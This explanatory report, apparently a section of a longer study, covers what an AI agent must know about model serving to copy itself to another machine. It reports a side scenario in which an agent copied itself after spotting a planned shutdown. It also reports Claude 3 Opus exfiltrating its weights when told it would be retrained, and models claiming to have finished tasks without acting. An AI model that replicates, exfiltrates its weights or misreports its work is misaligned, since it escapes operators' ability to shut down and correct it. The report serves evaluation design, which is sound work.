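# What an AI Agent Must Know About Model Serving to Replicate Itself

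## What it takes for a model to run somewhere else

AI safety researchers use "self-replication" to mean that an AI system makes a working copy of itself on another computer, with no person doing the work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes in its definition that the copies can replicate across the internet. The concern is that an agent that has spread is harder to control. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, point out that an operator can shut down an agent that runs in one place, but once it has spread, someone has to disable every copy.

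Researchers have tested language models for this ability since 2023, and developers' policies on it have changed since then. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. Anthropic demoted it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the policy's safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

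A computer worm is a small program that runs on almost any machine of the right type, while a language model is a large set of numbers that needs other software and some costly hardware to run.

### From a file to an answer

A trained model is stored on disk as weights, one or more files of numbers produced by training. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of the models in the Palisade experiment, are about 119 gigabytes. To use them, someone has to start an inference server, a program that loads the weights into memory and replies to requests with the model's output. Inference servers use an inference runtime, software that already contains the methods for running many kinds of model. One open-source runtime, vLLM, supports NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, Google TPUs, AWS Trainium chips and Intel CPUs, according to PyTorch's *vLLM* page. All of these except the CPUs are accelerators, chips that do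 a model's arithmetic fast enough to be useful.

*Tangram* (2025), a paper on shortening server start-up, divides the work before the first request into three stages. The software first sets up its libraries and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of layers that holds the weights. It then moves the weights into the accelerator's memory. Finally, it does a trial run to determine how to divide the memory among the data the model needs while running. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces much the same sequence through vLLM's code and describes the checks along the way, which confirm that the accelerator supports the model's number format and has enough memory available. If either check fails, the server won't start, even if all the model's files are on the disk.

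Once the server is running, requests arrive as text. The runtime converts the text into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). During prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in one pass and produces the first token of its answer. It then generates the rest one token at a time, using each new token as input to the next pass, in a phase called decode. The runtime keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache so that the model does not have to recompute them. Generation stops at a length limit or when the model emits an end token, and the runtime converts the output back into text.

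Accelerator memory matters so much because of decode. Each pass does relatively little arithmetic but has to read the model's weights again, so read speed limits how fast the model can generate text, as both Gordic and *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explain. In the basic case, a 500-token answer takes about 500 passes. Reading the weights from disk every time would be very slow, so servers normally hold them in fast memory on the accelerator. A model's size therefore strictly limits where it can run. Air and colleagues needed two H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each for the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, while one A100 was enough for a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family.

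Serving a loaded model over the web takes another layer of software, which listens for requests and passes them on. Without it, the engine at the core of vLLM can process prompts that a programmer gives it directly, but Gordic notes that it cannot serve anyone over the web.

### From an answer to an action

The server outputs text. An agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on a computer, also needs a program called a harness to act on that text. Bolin explains how the harness works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. It assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can repeat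 this loop hundreds of times.

Codex sends the whole conversation with every request instead of relying on the server to store it. The harness therefore keeps the record of what the agent has done and what it is supposed to be doing. The weights contain none of this, so a copy of the weights alone would have no task on a new machine. This is why the agents in the Palisade experiment had to pass on a prompt as well as a model.

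The harness and the model can also be far apart. Codex CLI runs on the user's own computer and sends requests to the model at a web address, which the user can change in a settings file. The agent's commands take effect on the user's machine, but its weights may be in a data centre that the harness identifies only by that address.

The terms "harness" and "scaffold" are not used consistently. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the loop and calls the system prompt and tool descriptions scaffolding. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the two terms interchangeably, and this report uses "harness" in that broader sense. The Anthropic article adds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Copying an agent likewise means copying both.

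### What counts as a replica

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) of Fudan University write that replication is "not a simple copy-and-paste" because the copy has to run as a service that can handle incoming instructions. In their set-up, the new machine runs one program that serves the model and another that runs the agent and sends queries to the model. The new machine starts with only basic software, so the agent also has to find out what is missing and install it. In some runs of the Palisade experiment, the agent transferred the weights but never got an answer from the copied model.

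Lists of what has to reach the new machine differ mostly in vocabulary. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists model weights, application code and runtime environment, while Air and colleagues list weights, inference runtime and harness, and add the prompt. An agent doesn't have to copy all of these from its old machine, since it can install a public runtime on the new one. Neither list includes hardware, which can't be copied, so the target must already have suitable GPUs and enough disk space. Air and colleagues count this requirement among the limits on their result, because only a small fraction of internet-facing servers meet it.

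To count as a replica here, a copy must at least answer requests independently of the original. Air and colleagues count a run as a success once the new model responds to requests, whether or not it could go on to do anything else. Pan and colleagues explicitly require that the replica can survive without the main system. Without this requirement, an agent could appear to succeed by copying its harness to a new machine and leaving the model's address unchanged. The new harness would respond to instructions, but every response would come from the old server, and the responses would end when that server went down.

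A stricter criterion is that the copy can repeat the process. Air and colleagues test this separately as chain replication, in which a replica launches a new agent that attempts the next copy. This requires much more than a server that responds to queries, since a model with no harness and no instructions can answer questions indefinitely without copying anything. Pan and colleagues' definition is close to this criterion. It requires a copy with the same functionality as the original, on the ground that such a copy could replicate further. At the end of a run, however, they check that the model server and the agent server are running and respond to queries. A success in their main experiment therefore establishes that the agent is responsive. It is reasonable to infer that the agent could also copy itself again, but the check does not test this.

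In the Palisade experiment, agents built on Claude and GPT models installed Qwen's weights because they could not transfer their own. Those runs are good evidence of how well the agents can set up a model on an unfamiliar machine, but they are not cases of a model copying itself.

### Open-weight and closed models

Claude and GPT-5.4 are closed models. Their weights stay on the developer's or a partner's machines, and everyone else uses the models by sending requests. Qwen is an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download its weights. Pan and colleagues mainly chose open-weight models for this reason. An agent built on OpenAI's o1 could copy its harness anywhere, but if OpenAI shut down the o1 server, both the agent and its copy would stop.

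An agent built on an open-weight model has comparatively little to learn about its own circumstances. If it can establish which model it is, down to the version, it can download the weights from a public source and need not locate the files on its own server. In a minority of the successful Palisade runs, the agent worked out that its model was available on Hugging Face, a public repository of models, and downloaded it from there, although nobody had suggested this. Documentation for the common runtimes is also public. But an operator may have trained the model further in private, in which case the public files would give the agent a closely related model rather than a copy of its own.

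No such shortcut exists for a closed model. The agent would have to learn which machines hold the weights, in what form, and what software and hardware the developer uses to serve them. It can't learn any of this from a harness that holds only a web address. Air and colleagues add that a rogue frontier system would have to exfiltrate its weights (move them out without authorisation) or recreate them, and that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware to run. They do not regard these barriers as fixed, since smaller open-weight models are improving quickly and a capable agent might settle for a different model or a cheaper way of serving one. But an agent that settles for a different model would not be copying itself in the ordinary sense.

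### Ability and inclination

Air and colleagues split self-replication into capability, whether a system can succeed if it tries, and propensity, whether it tries. Their experiment measures capability. They prompt the agent to break into a target machine and set up a copy there. Pan and colleagues also assign replication as a task in their main experiment. But they report cases from a side scenario in which an agent working on an unrelated task found signs of a planned shutdown and copied itself without explicit instruction.

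How much motive matters is in dispute. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* post, which introduces a benchmark of replication skills, suggests that a lack of capability may do more than a lack of motive to prevent replication in the wild. Some laboratory work supports this. Air and colleagues report that Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then exfiltrated its weights in 35–80% of trials, against 0.5% in the control condition. However, the researchers designed the situation to provoke this behaviour. The Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, and Air and colleagues think that current systems may not yet have any persistent motivation to replicate. On this evidence, the inclination to replicate depends heavily on circumstances, and a high capability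 score is a poor guide to it.

Ability and willingness are hard to separate even in a capability test, because models sometimes decline the task. Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their success rates. The AI Security Institute saw subtler forms of avoidance, such as models claiming to have finished without taking any action or ignoring subtasks that seemed ethically dubious. Such runs can count as failures even though they don't show whether the model could have done the task.

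Capability in turn requires an agent to plan over a long task, recover from errors, have some access to machines, and have relevant knowledge. This section is about the last requirement, specifically knowledge of how models run and how the agent's own model runs.

### Four needs

The AI Security Institute arrived at its list of required capabilities by a version of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that works back from an outcome to the conditions that would produce it. Its four are obtaining model weights, replicating onto compute, obtaining resources, and persistence. For a question about knowledge it helps to draw the lines slightly differently and keep the hardware apart from the software that runs on it:

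- Weights: a complete copy of the model's files, whether from the agent's own server or from a public source.
- Compute: a machine with enough accelerator memory and disk space for that model, along with the money or access to use it. The Institute puts this under resources.
- A working server: weights, runtime and hardware that fit together well enough for the model to answer, and for an agent also a harness with its instructions. This is most of what the Institute means by replicating onto compute.
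- Continued operation: a replica that goes on answering after the first reply, through crashes and restarts and for as long as the machine remains available. The Institute's "persistence" is broader, and includes evading a return to human control for extended periods.

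## Three kinds of knowledge: general facts, practical skill and facts about one's own deployment

Each of these four needs takes more than one kind of knowledge. To obtain its own weights, for instance, an agent has to recognise the file formats that developers use for models, move a very large amount of data without corrupting it, and know which machine has the files. Someone could manage any one of these and not the others. It helps to separate three kinds of knowledge, each with its own test question:

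- General serving knowledge consists of facts and methods that hold for serving any model, of the sort that documentation and textbooks contain. How much memory does a model of a given size need?
- Practical serving skill is the ability to get a particular model running on particular hardware, including diagnosing and repairing failures. Can the agent get that model answering on this machine?
- Deployment-specific knowledge consists of facts about one running system. Which machine holds the weights that are producing this answer?

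The memory needed to serve a model is roughly the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) times the bytes each one takes up, plus some working space. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model in the Palisade experiment takes up about 119 gigabytes, or about one byte per parameter. The answers to such questions are the same for every agent, so an examiner can write an answer key in advance. There is no answer key for practical serving skill, and the only convincing evidence of it is a server that responds. The question of where the agent's own weights are stored has a short factual answer, but that answer differs between deployments and can become false if the operator moves the model.

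An agent that sets up a server on a new machine also has to learn facts about that machine, such as how much GPU memory is free. It is simplest to count these under practical serving skill, because the agent can find them by running a command on the machine. Deployment-specific knowledge is about the system the agent is already running on, which it may be unable to inspect.

Here, an agent knows something if it can reliably use it to get things done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* takes a similar, functional account of belief from Robert Stalnaker, in which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Whether a language model literally knows anything is a separate dispute.

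### Knowing that and knowing how

The difference between general serving knowledge and practical serving skill is an instance of an old philosophical distinction. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), Ryle attacked the view that acting intelligently means considering a true statement and then acting on it. His main example is a poor chess player who memorises every rule and tactical maxim a clever player can think of. He may still play badly, because the right maxim might not occur to him at the right moment, or he might not see that it applies or how to apply it.

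Ryle argues that a further fact about when each maxim applies wouldn't be enough for the poor player, because he would have to apply that fact too, and so would need another, without end. Ryle adapts a case from Lewis Carroll in which a pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but fails to see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this as well and still doesn't see it. However many statements the teacher adds, the pupil has to draw the conclusion himself. An agent could be in much the same position if it can explain how the KV cache uses up memory but doesn't connect this with the error message it has just received.

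Ryle also contrasts drill with training. A circus seal learns its tricks by drill and performs them without thought. A recruit who is trained to read maps learns what counts as a mistake and how to correct it, so he can judge his own performance. Practical skill in model serving requires training in this sense, because it includes repairing failures that nobody described to the agent beforehand.

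Ryle went further in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he wrote that calling someone shrewd or silly describes what they can or can't do, not whether they know some truth. He added that know-how, unlike knowledge of a fact, can be partial. On this view, an agent that can serve a small model on one GPU but can't spread a large one across several has part of the know-how.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in their 2001 article *Knowing How* that know-how is a kind of propositional knowledge, or knowledge that something is the case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view, Mary knows how to swim if there is a way of swimming that she knows is a way for her to swim. Their main argument is linguistic. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has much the same form as "Mary knows where her piano is", which means that Mary knows the answer to a question. They also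 think they can stop Ryle's regress, because it requires that considering a statement is always intentional, and often it isn't. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without setting out to think about it.

This account faces an obvious difficulty. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner that this is a way for him to swim too. The beginner believes it but still cannot swim. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that the beginner must know this under a "practical mode of presentation", which roughly means thinking of the method as someone who can carry it out does. Critics complain that this is obscure or that it is just know-how under another name, and Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that it does not solve the problem. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the idea more precise by comparing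 it to a computer program. She proposes that a system represents a task practically when it breaks the task into steps it can already execute. Stanley (2011) accepts in *Know How* that people cannot always learn a fact by reading a book, because a description alone does not supply every way of thinking about a thing.

Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, criticizes the linguistic argument, holding that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously. Several philosophers object that grammar is weak evidence about the mind. The grammar also varies between languages. Russian, for example, has a verb for knowing how to do something, and that verb is never followed by a question.

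Suppose that an agent answers every exam question about model serving correctly but still cannot start a server. Ryle would say that the agent knows the facts but applies them badly, and that it needs practice and correction more than further facts. Stanley and Williamson would say that the agent lacks a piece of knowledge, because it doesn't know, in the practical way, that some sequence of steps is a way for it to start this server. The exam did not test for this knowledge, and a written exam may be unable to. On either view, a perfect exam score does not prove that an agent can serve a model.

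A cruder version of the propositional view, without practical modes of presentation, makes the stronger prediction that whenever the agent fails, some set of written facts would let it succeed. Evaluators can check this case by case. The agent lacked a fact if one line about an incompatible driver gets the server running, but it lacks skill if it has the documentation and a correct diagnosis and still fails. Williams (2008), in *Propositional knowledge and know-how*, concludes that know-how sometimes, but not always, consists in propositional knowledge, which seems the safest assumption for test designers.

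### Knowing which machine is one's own

An agent could read a great deal about data centres and become very good at setting up servers through practice without learning where its own weights are.

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe that he was making it. In another example, a man who wrote a hiking guide stands lost beside Gilmore Lake. He knows the best way out from Gilmore Lake, but he doesn't move because he isn't sure whether he is there or at Clyde Lake or Eagle Lake. Perry calls beliefs about where one is, when it is and who one is "locating beliefs". He points out that two campers could agree on every sentence in the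 guidebook and still disagree about where they are.

A language model's training data might include an accurate description of how its developer serves models. The model could repeat and explain this description without realising that it applied to itself, or without knowing which of the machines described was running it at that moment.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, uses another of Perry's examples to explain what is missing. Rudolf Lingens has lost his memory and is lost in the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building. Reading teaches him more about what the world is like, but it can't guarantee that he learns where in the world he is. He also needs to look around. If the books establish that exactly one person is in surroundings like the ones he sees, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens in aisle five on the sixth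 floor, he can work out who and where he is. Lewis concludes that some knowledge consists in ascribing a property to oneself, such as being in aisle five. He calls this knowledge *de se* and holds that it can't be reduced to knowledge of what sort of world one lives in.

To show that the gap can remain even when someone knows every such fact, Lewis imagines two gods who know everything that is true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is.

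A similar problem can arise in ordinary model serving, where an operator may run identical copies of a model on many machines at once. A copy with a complete inventory of those machines would still not know which entry was its own. It would need evidence connected to its own operation, such as a log showing which machine was handling its current request, just as Lingens needs to look around to learn where he is. An agent's closest equivalent to looking around is using its tools, but these may show it only the machine running the harness, rather than the one running the model.

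Locating facts can also become false when an agent is copied. Suppose the agent's working record contains the line "my weights are on machine A". If the agent sets up a replica on machine B and gives it the record, the replica starts with a false belief about itself. Copying doesn't change whether the general facts in the record are true.

Some philosophers deny that beliefs about oneself raise a special problem. They see only a general puzzle about belief, in which someone knows a thing under one description and fails to recognise it under another. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that beliefs such as his own in the supermarket cannot be expressed without words like "I" and "now". On either view, an agent looking for its weights has to match "the machine producing this answer" to one entry in the inventory, and general knowledge of model serving is not enough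 to identify that entry.

### Knowledge and access

An agent might know how model serving works and exactly where its weights are stored, but still be unable to copy them because it lacks the credentials to access them.

Philosophers make a related distinction with the example of a pianist who loses her arms in an accident. Many hold that she still knows how to play the piano. Those who tie know-how to ability, as Ryle is often read as doing, say that she keeps a general ability to play and lacks only the ability to play in her present circumstances. Similarly, when an engineer who ran a company's model servers leaves and the company cancels her login, she still knows everything she knew before, including which machines hold the weights, but she can no longer reach those machines.

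Conversely, an agent may use a program that has permission to read every file on a server and still not know which files are the weights, or even that the server holds any.

Passwords blur the line between knowledge and access, because a password is both a fact someone can know and a means of getting in. It makes sense to class it as access, because an operator can revoke what it allows at any time by changing it, but can't remove anyone's understanding of how much memory a model needs. Money and hardware also count as access, since an agent might know exactly which GPUs it needs and have no way to pay for them.

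This affects how to read a failed test. A run of the Palisade experiment that ended at the break-in, for example, gives no evidence about whether the agent could have served the model. Evaluators who want to measure serving skill alone have to give the agent access to the machine at the start.

### Four hard cases

An agent can also succeed at replication without the knowledge that its success seems to demonstrate.

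An agent could remember almost nothing about serving models and look up nearly everything it needs. It could not look up everything, because it has to recognise which page is relevant and know how to act on it, and if Ryle is right, looking that up too would start a regress. Still, people do learn how to do things from manuals, and while the agent has the right page in its context, it has the general serving knowledge that its weights lack. If it then produces a working server, that is good evidence of practical serving skill but no evidence that the facts are in its weights. For an agent with an internet connection, it may hardly matter whether it remembers the facts or looks them up.

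It matters how much the agent depends on the page being right. The philosopher Yuri Cath describes a man called Charlie who learns to change a light bulb from a manual. The instructions he reads are accurate, but the manual's disgruntled author filled the rest of it with misleading ones. Cath thinks Charlie still knows how to change a bulb, and others are less sure. An agent that follows a page written for its exact version of the runtime is in a similar position, because it might have failed with last year's page.

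In another case, someone has written the exact commands for serving a certain model into the agent's harness, and the model only has to repeat them in order. The knowledge then came from the person who wrote the commands. Ryle remarks that nobody could define a good chef as one who cites the recipes of Mrs Beeton, the Victorian cookery writer, because a chef's excellence is in the cooking. The agent as a whole may still have the know-how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, in discussing joint action, that two people can make a risotto together even if only one of them knows how to season it. A model and a harness can likewise do together what the model could not do alone. If the aim is to find out whether a particular agent could spread, their combined result is the relevant one, because the agent would take its harness along. But it would be a mistake to credit the model with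 that result and expect the same from it in a harness without the commands.

A classic computer worm copies itself without any of the three kinds of knowledge, because its programmer had the relevant knowledge and wrote a program that needs none. People do credit simple creatures with know-how, for instance when they say that ants know how to carry food back to the nest. One reply is that an ant's behaviour is directed at a goal, as human skill is, but may not be open to revision for good reasons, as human skill is. The lack of such revision is even clearer in a worm, which fails on a kind of machine that its programmer didn't foresee and then fails in the same way on the next such machine.

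The worm also shows that a model could in principle spread without knowing how. Someone could write an ordinary program that carries a language model from one machine to another and starts it each time. A test of the model's knowledge would not detect this possibility.

Finally, an agent may succeed because the default settings happened to fit. It issues the standard command, the model happens to be small enough for the GPU, and the server starts. Philosophers who discuss know-how are suspicious of lucky success. Somebody who defuses a bomb by picking the correct wire at random has not defused it intentionally and does not seem to have known how. Repeating the test would soon expose a guess like that, but an agent whose defaults fit the test machine will pass on that machine every time. Katherine Hawley's example of Susie and Joe is closer to this case. Susie wants to annoy Joe and believes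 that her smoking does it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he hates the way she taps on the cigarette packet whenever she smokes. Susie succeeds every time and still doesn't know how to annoy him. Competent engineers also use defaults all the time, but they can tell when the defaults won't work.

### What a test has to vary

Success in one set-up has too many possible explanations to count as evidence that the model itself has the knowledge. Evaluators can rule some out by changing one feature of the set-up at a time and rerunning the task.

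| Change to the set-up | If the agent still succeeds | If the agent now fails |
|---|---|---|
| Take away the documentation | The model probably has the general facts in its weights | The agent was relying on looking them up |
| Supply documentation for an older version | The agent can notice wrong instructions and work around them | The agent was following the text step by step |
| Remove hints and recipes from the prompt and harness | The model can work out the steps for itself | The hints supplied something that the model lacked |
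| Use a machine on which the default settings fail | The agent can diagnose a problem and adapt | The defaults may explain the earlier success |

Hints are most informative when evaluators add them gradually, starting with only the goal and ending with full instructions, as some replication experiments have done. The point at which the agent begins to succeed suggests what it was missing. Evaluators should distinguish hints that state a fact from hints that give the next command, since an agent can use a command without understanding why it works.

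Unfamiliar hardware is hard to arrange, because even an unusual machine's typical error message may appear, along with the fix, on a forum in the model's training data. The agent would then be closer to Ryle's seal than to his recruit. A safer method is to introduce a fault, or a combination of faults, with no published solution, and to have a human expert confirm that the task is still possible. Without that check, the agent might fail only because the machine cannot be made to work.

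Testing deployment-specific knowledge requires a different sort of variation, in which the correct answer changes. Evaluators would run the same model on several hosts and ask it each time where its weights are. If it names the same cloud provider wherever it runs, it is making a plausible guess that will be right only by coincidence.

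## General knowledge of serving a model: memory, software and scale

Anyone serving an unfamiliar model first has to work out whether it will fit on the hardware. The memory needed for the weights depends on how many bytes each parameter takes up. Developers commonly release models in BF16, a 16-bit format that takes two bytes per parameter. FP8, an 8-bit format, takes one.

Air and colleagues don't state the precision of the Qwen3.5-122B-A10B weights in the Palisade experiment, but their size of 119 GB suggests a format that uses one byte per parameter. The weights left about 41 GB of memory on two H100s for everything else. At two bytes per parameter, they would take up 244 GB, slightly more than three H100s can hold, so the model would need at least four.

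The hardware listed in vLLM's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B*, a page of instructions for serving this model, is more generous than the arithmetic requires:

| Bytes per parameter | Size of weights | Fewest 80 GB GPUs that hold them | Hardware on vLLM's page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (BF16) | 244 GB | 4 | 8 H100s or 4 H200s |
| 1 (FP8) | 122 GB | 2 | 4 H100s or 2 H200s |
| 0.5 (Int4) | 61 GB | 1 | One 80 GB GPU |

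vLLM doesn't explain the difference. Its basic commands allow for requests of up to 262,144 tokens, which need memory beyond the weights, and it probably leaves a margin for heavy use. Air and colleagues ran the model on half the number of H100s that vLLM lists for FP8, so an agent that read the list as a minimum would rule out a machine that works.

The advertised parameter count can also be incomplete. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, lists 552 billion "backbone" parameters in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The model has another 196 billion in Engram, a large table where it looks up stored information. At one byte each, those add 196 GB that an estimate based on the advertised count would miss.

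### The key-value cache

After the weights, the largest use of memory is usually the KV cache (KV stands for key-value). Attention layers let a model draw on earlier parts of the text. For every token, each of these layers computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that the server stores for use with later tokens. For a standard design, the size of the cache is:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

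The factor of 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value. An attention layer divides its work among several heads, and the head dimension is the length of each head's key or value vector.

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has 48 layers, 12 of which use full attention. According to *Qwen3.5 122B-A10B MoE*, the model card for a compressed version, the other 36 store a fixed amount of data regardless of the text's length. The card lists 2 key-value heads, and ApX, a third-party catalogue of models, gives a head dimension of 256. At two bytes per number, each token's keys and values therefore take 2 × 12 × 2 × 256 × 2 = 24,576 bytes. A request of the maximum length, 262,144 tokens, takes about 6.4 GB. The 41 GB left over in the Palisade set-up would hold about six such requests, or somewhat fewer after allowing for the runtime's working memory.

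Someone who knew the formula but counted all 48 layers would get 25.8 GB per request, four times the correct figure. Qwen's card for a smaller model in the family also lists full attention in only 10 of 40 layers, so this mistake is easy to make for the whole family.

Cache sizes differ far more across other models. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports 516 KB per token for Llama 3.1 405B, 328 KB for Qwen2.5 72B and 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3. At 328 KB per token, one request of 131,072 tokens would take up 43 GB, more than the Palisade set-up had free. DeepSeek-V3 uses less memory because it stores a compressed version of the keys and values, so the standard formula doesn't apply to it. The main cache in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* takes 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens fit in under 1 GB. That is 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model, so rules of thumb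 from older models can be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

A model can load and then fail on a long request because of the cache. The weights take up a fixed amount of memory, but the cache grows with every token, and each simultaneous request needs its own. vLLM checks at startup whether a request of the maximum length would fit. If it wouldn't, operators usually lower the maximum. The server then starts, but it rejects any request above the new limit.

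This matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because the conversation its harness resends grows as it works. A replica might pass a test with a one-line prompt and then stop working an hour into its first task.

### Fewer bits per number

If a model is too large for the hardware, the simplest remedy is quantization, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. NVIDIA publishes a version of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model with 4 bits per number instead of 16, and estimates that this cuts disk space and GPU memory by a factor of about four. The factor is approximate because NVIDIA converts only some of the model's operations. A server can also quantize the cache. Using FP8 reduces the cache for a full-length Qwen request from 6.4 GB to 3.2 GB.

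Decoding usually gets faster too, because each pass reads fewer bytes. The arithmetic speeds up only if the chip has circuits for the format. DeepSeek stores most of the weights of its V4 models in 4 bits, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) notes that existing hardware has no higher peak speed for multiplying 4-bit numbers by 8-bit numbers than for multiplying two 8-bit numbers.

Quantization reduces accuracy because rounding changes every number slightly. DeepSeek limits the damage by simulating the rounding during the later stages of training, so that the model adapts to it. A model quantized only after training has not adapted in this way. In *Qwen/Qwen3.5-122B-A10B*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one user reports that the 4-bit version of the model missed details in a long text that the FP8 version found when given the same analysis task. This is one person's experience with one task, but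 such a loss would be hard to notice in a short test.

An agent that quantized itself to fit on a smaller GPU would produce a replica that behaves slightly differently and may be less able to make the next copy.

### Splitting a model across GPUs

The other remedy is to use more GPUs, and there are several ways to divide the work among them.

Tensor parallelism splits each large table of weights in a layer across the GPUs. All the GPUs work on the same token at once, and each reads only its own share of the weights, so answers come faster. But the GPUs have to combine their partial results within every layer, which requires very fast connections, so engineers mostly use this method within a single machine. Air and colleagues used it to spread Qwen over two H100s. vLLM requires the number of GPUs to divide the number of attention heads evenly. Qwen has 32 heads, so it can run on two, four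 or eight GPUs, but not three.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a set of consecutive layers. Each GPU passes on only the output of its last layer, so a slower connection between machines is enough. However, each token goes through the GPUs one after another, so a single request runs no faster than it would on one GPU with enough memory. The GPUs are also idle much of the time unless the server has several requests in progress.

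Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, which now include most of the largest open-weight models. In these models, many layers contain a large number of separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Each expert layer of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has 256 experts, and the router picks eight of them. The layer also has one additional expert that processes every token. About 10 billion of the model's 122 billion parameters are used for each token.

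The arithmetic per token is therefore closer to that of a 10-billion-parameter model, but the server still needs memory for all the experts because the next token may use different ones. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for a model one-ninth its size that uses all 72 billion of its parameters for every token.

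Some of that memory can be off the accelerator. Zhao and colleagues mention the KTransformers runtime, which serves the complete DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second on a low-cost server with one consumer GPU. The experts can stay in the computer's ordinary memory, which is much slower than GPU memory but tolerable because each token needs only a few experts. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore run with less GPU memory than the basic arithmetic suggests, as long as the user can accept a slow server that handles few requests at a time.

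In expert parallelism, different GPUs hold different experts, so in every expert layer each token's data has to travel to the GPUs with the right experts and back. Zhao and colleagues calculate how long this takes if each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time and sends each one to nine experts. Over a network that carries 50 GB per second, the two transfers take about 121 microseconds per layer. The server alternates between two batches so that one can compute while the other communicates, which doubles the time per layer to 242 microseconds. Across the model's 61 layers this comes to 14.76 milliseconds per token, which limits each request to about 67 tokens per second. If all the GPUs were in a single rack with links of 900 GB per second, the limit would be about 1,200. Both limits are theoretical, and Zhao and colleagues have not tested the higher one, but they show how much a large model's speed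 can depend on the network.

Good software can hide much of this communication time. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that communication within an expert layer takes less total time than computation. Its software divides the experts into small groups and starts computing each group as soon as its data arrives, while the next group's data is still on its way. This made ordinary serving 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with strong software that does not combine the steps.

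Expert parallelism also requires the GPUs to stay synchronized. vLLM's engineers explain that a GPU with no requests of its own still has to run dummy passes, and that one long prompt can delay the whole group.

Engineers combine these methods to suit the load. *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), from LMSYS, the group behind another open-source runtime called SGLang, describes two arrangements for the same weights. For quick replies, LMSYS serves the model in two pipeline stages, each with tensor parallelism over eight GPUs. For the largest total output, it uses expert parallelism over 32 GPUs. The weights alone therefore don't determine how to serve the model.

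### Software that has to match

Even with plenty of memory, serving a model depends on a chain in which each link has to suit the ones next to it:

- The driver lets the operating system control the GPU.
- The accelerator library, such as CUDA for NVIDIA chips or ROCm for AMD chips, supplies the basic routines for arithmetic and needs a recent enough driver.
- The inference runtime needs the right version of that library, and it has to contain code for the model's particular architecture.
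- The model's files have to be in a format and precision that the runtime can read.
- The chat template turns a conversation into the exact arrangement of text and markers that the model saw in training.

Faults at different links look very different. vLLM needs version 0.17.0 or later for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and an older version may fail to load the model. Errors in the model's files can be more obscure. In another post in *Qwen/Qwen3.5-122B-A10B*, a user reports an error in which one side of a block of weights was 1,536 numbers long instead of the required 3,072, or the reverse. The user suspected that whoever quantized the model had prepared it for two GPUs instead of one. That guess is consistent with one size being exactly half the other, but the error message gives only the sizes, not the cause.

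A mistake in a request to the model may produce no error. The hosting company mittwald, which offers the same model, warns customers that the setting for turning off the model's reasoning must go inside a particular group of template options. If they put it anywhere else, the server silently ignores it and answers anyway.

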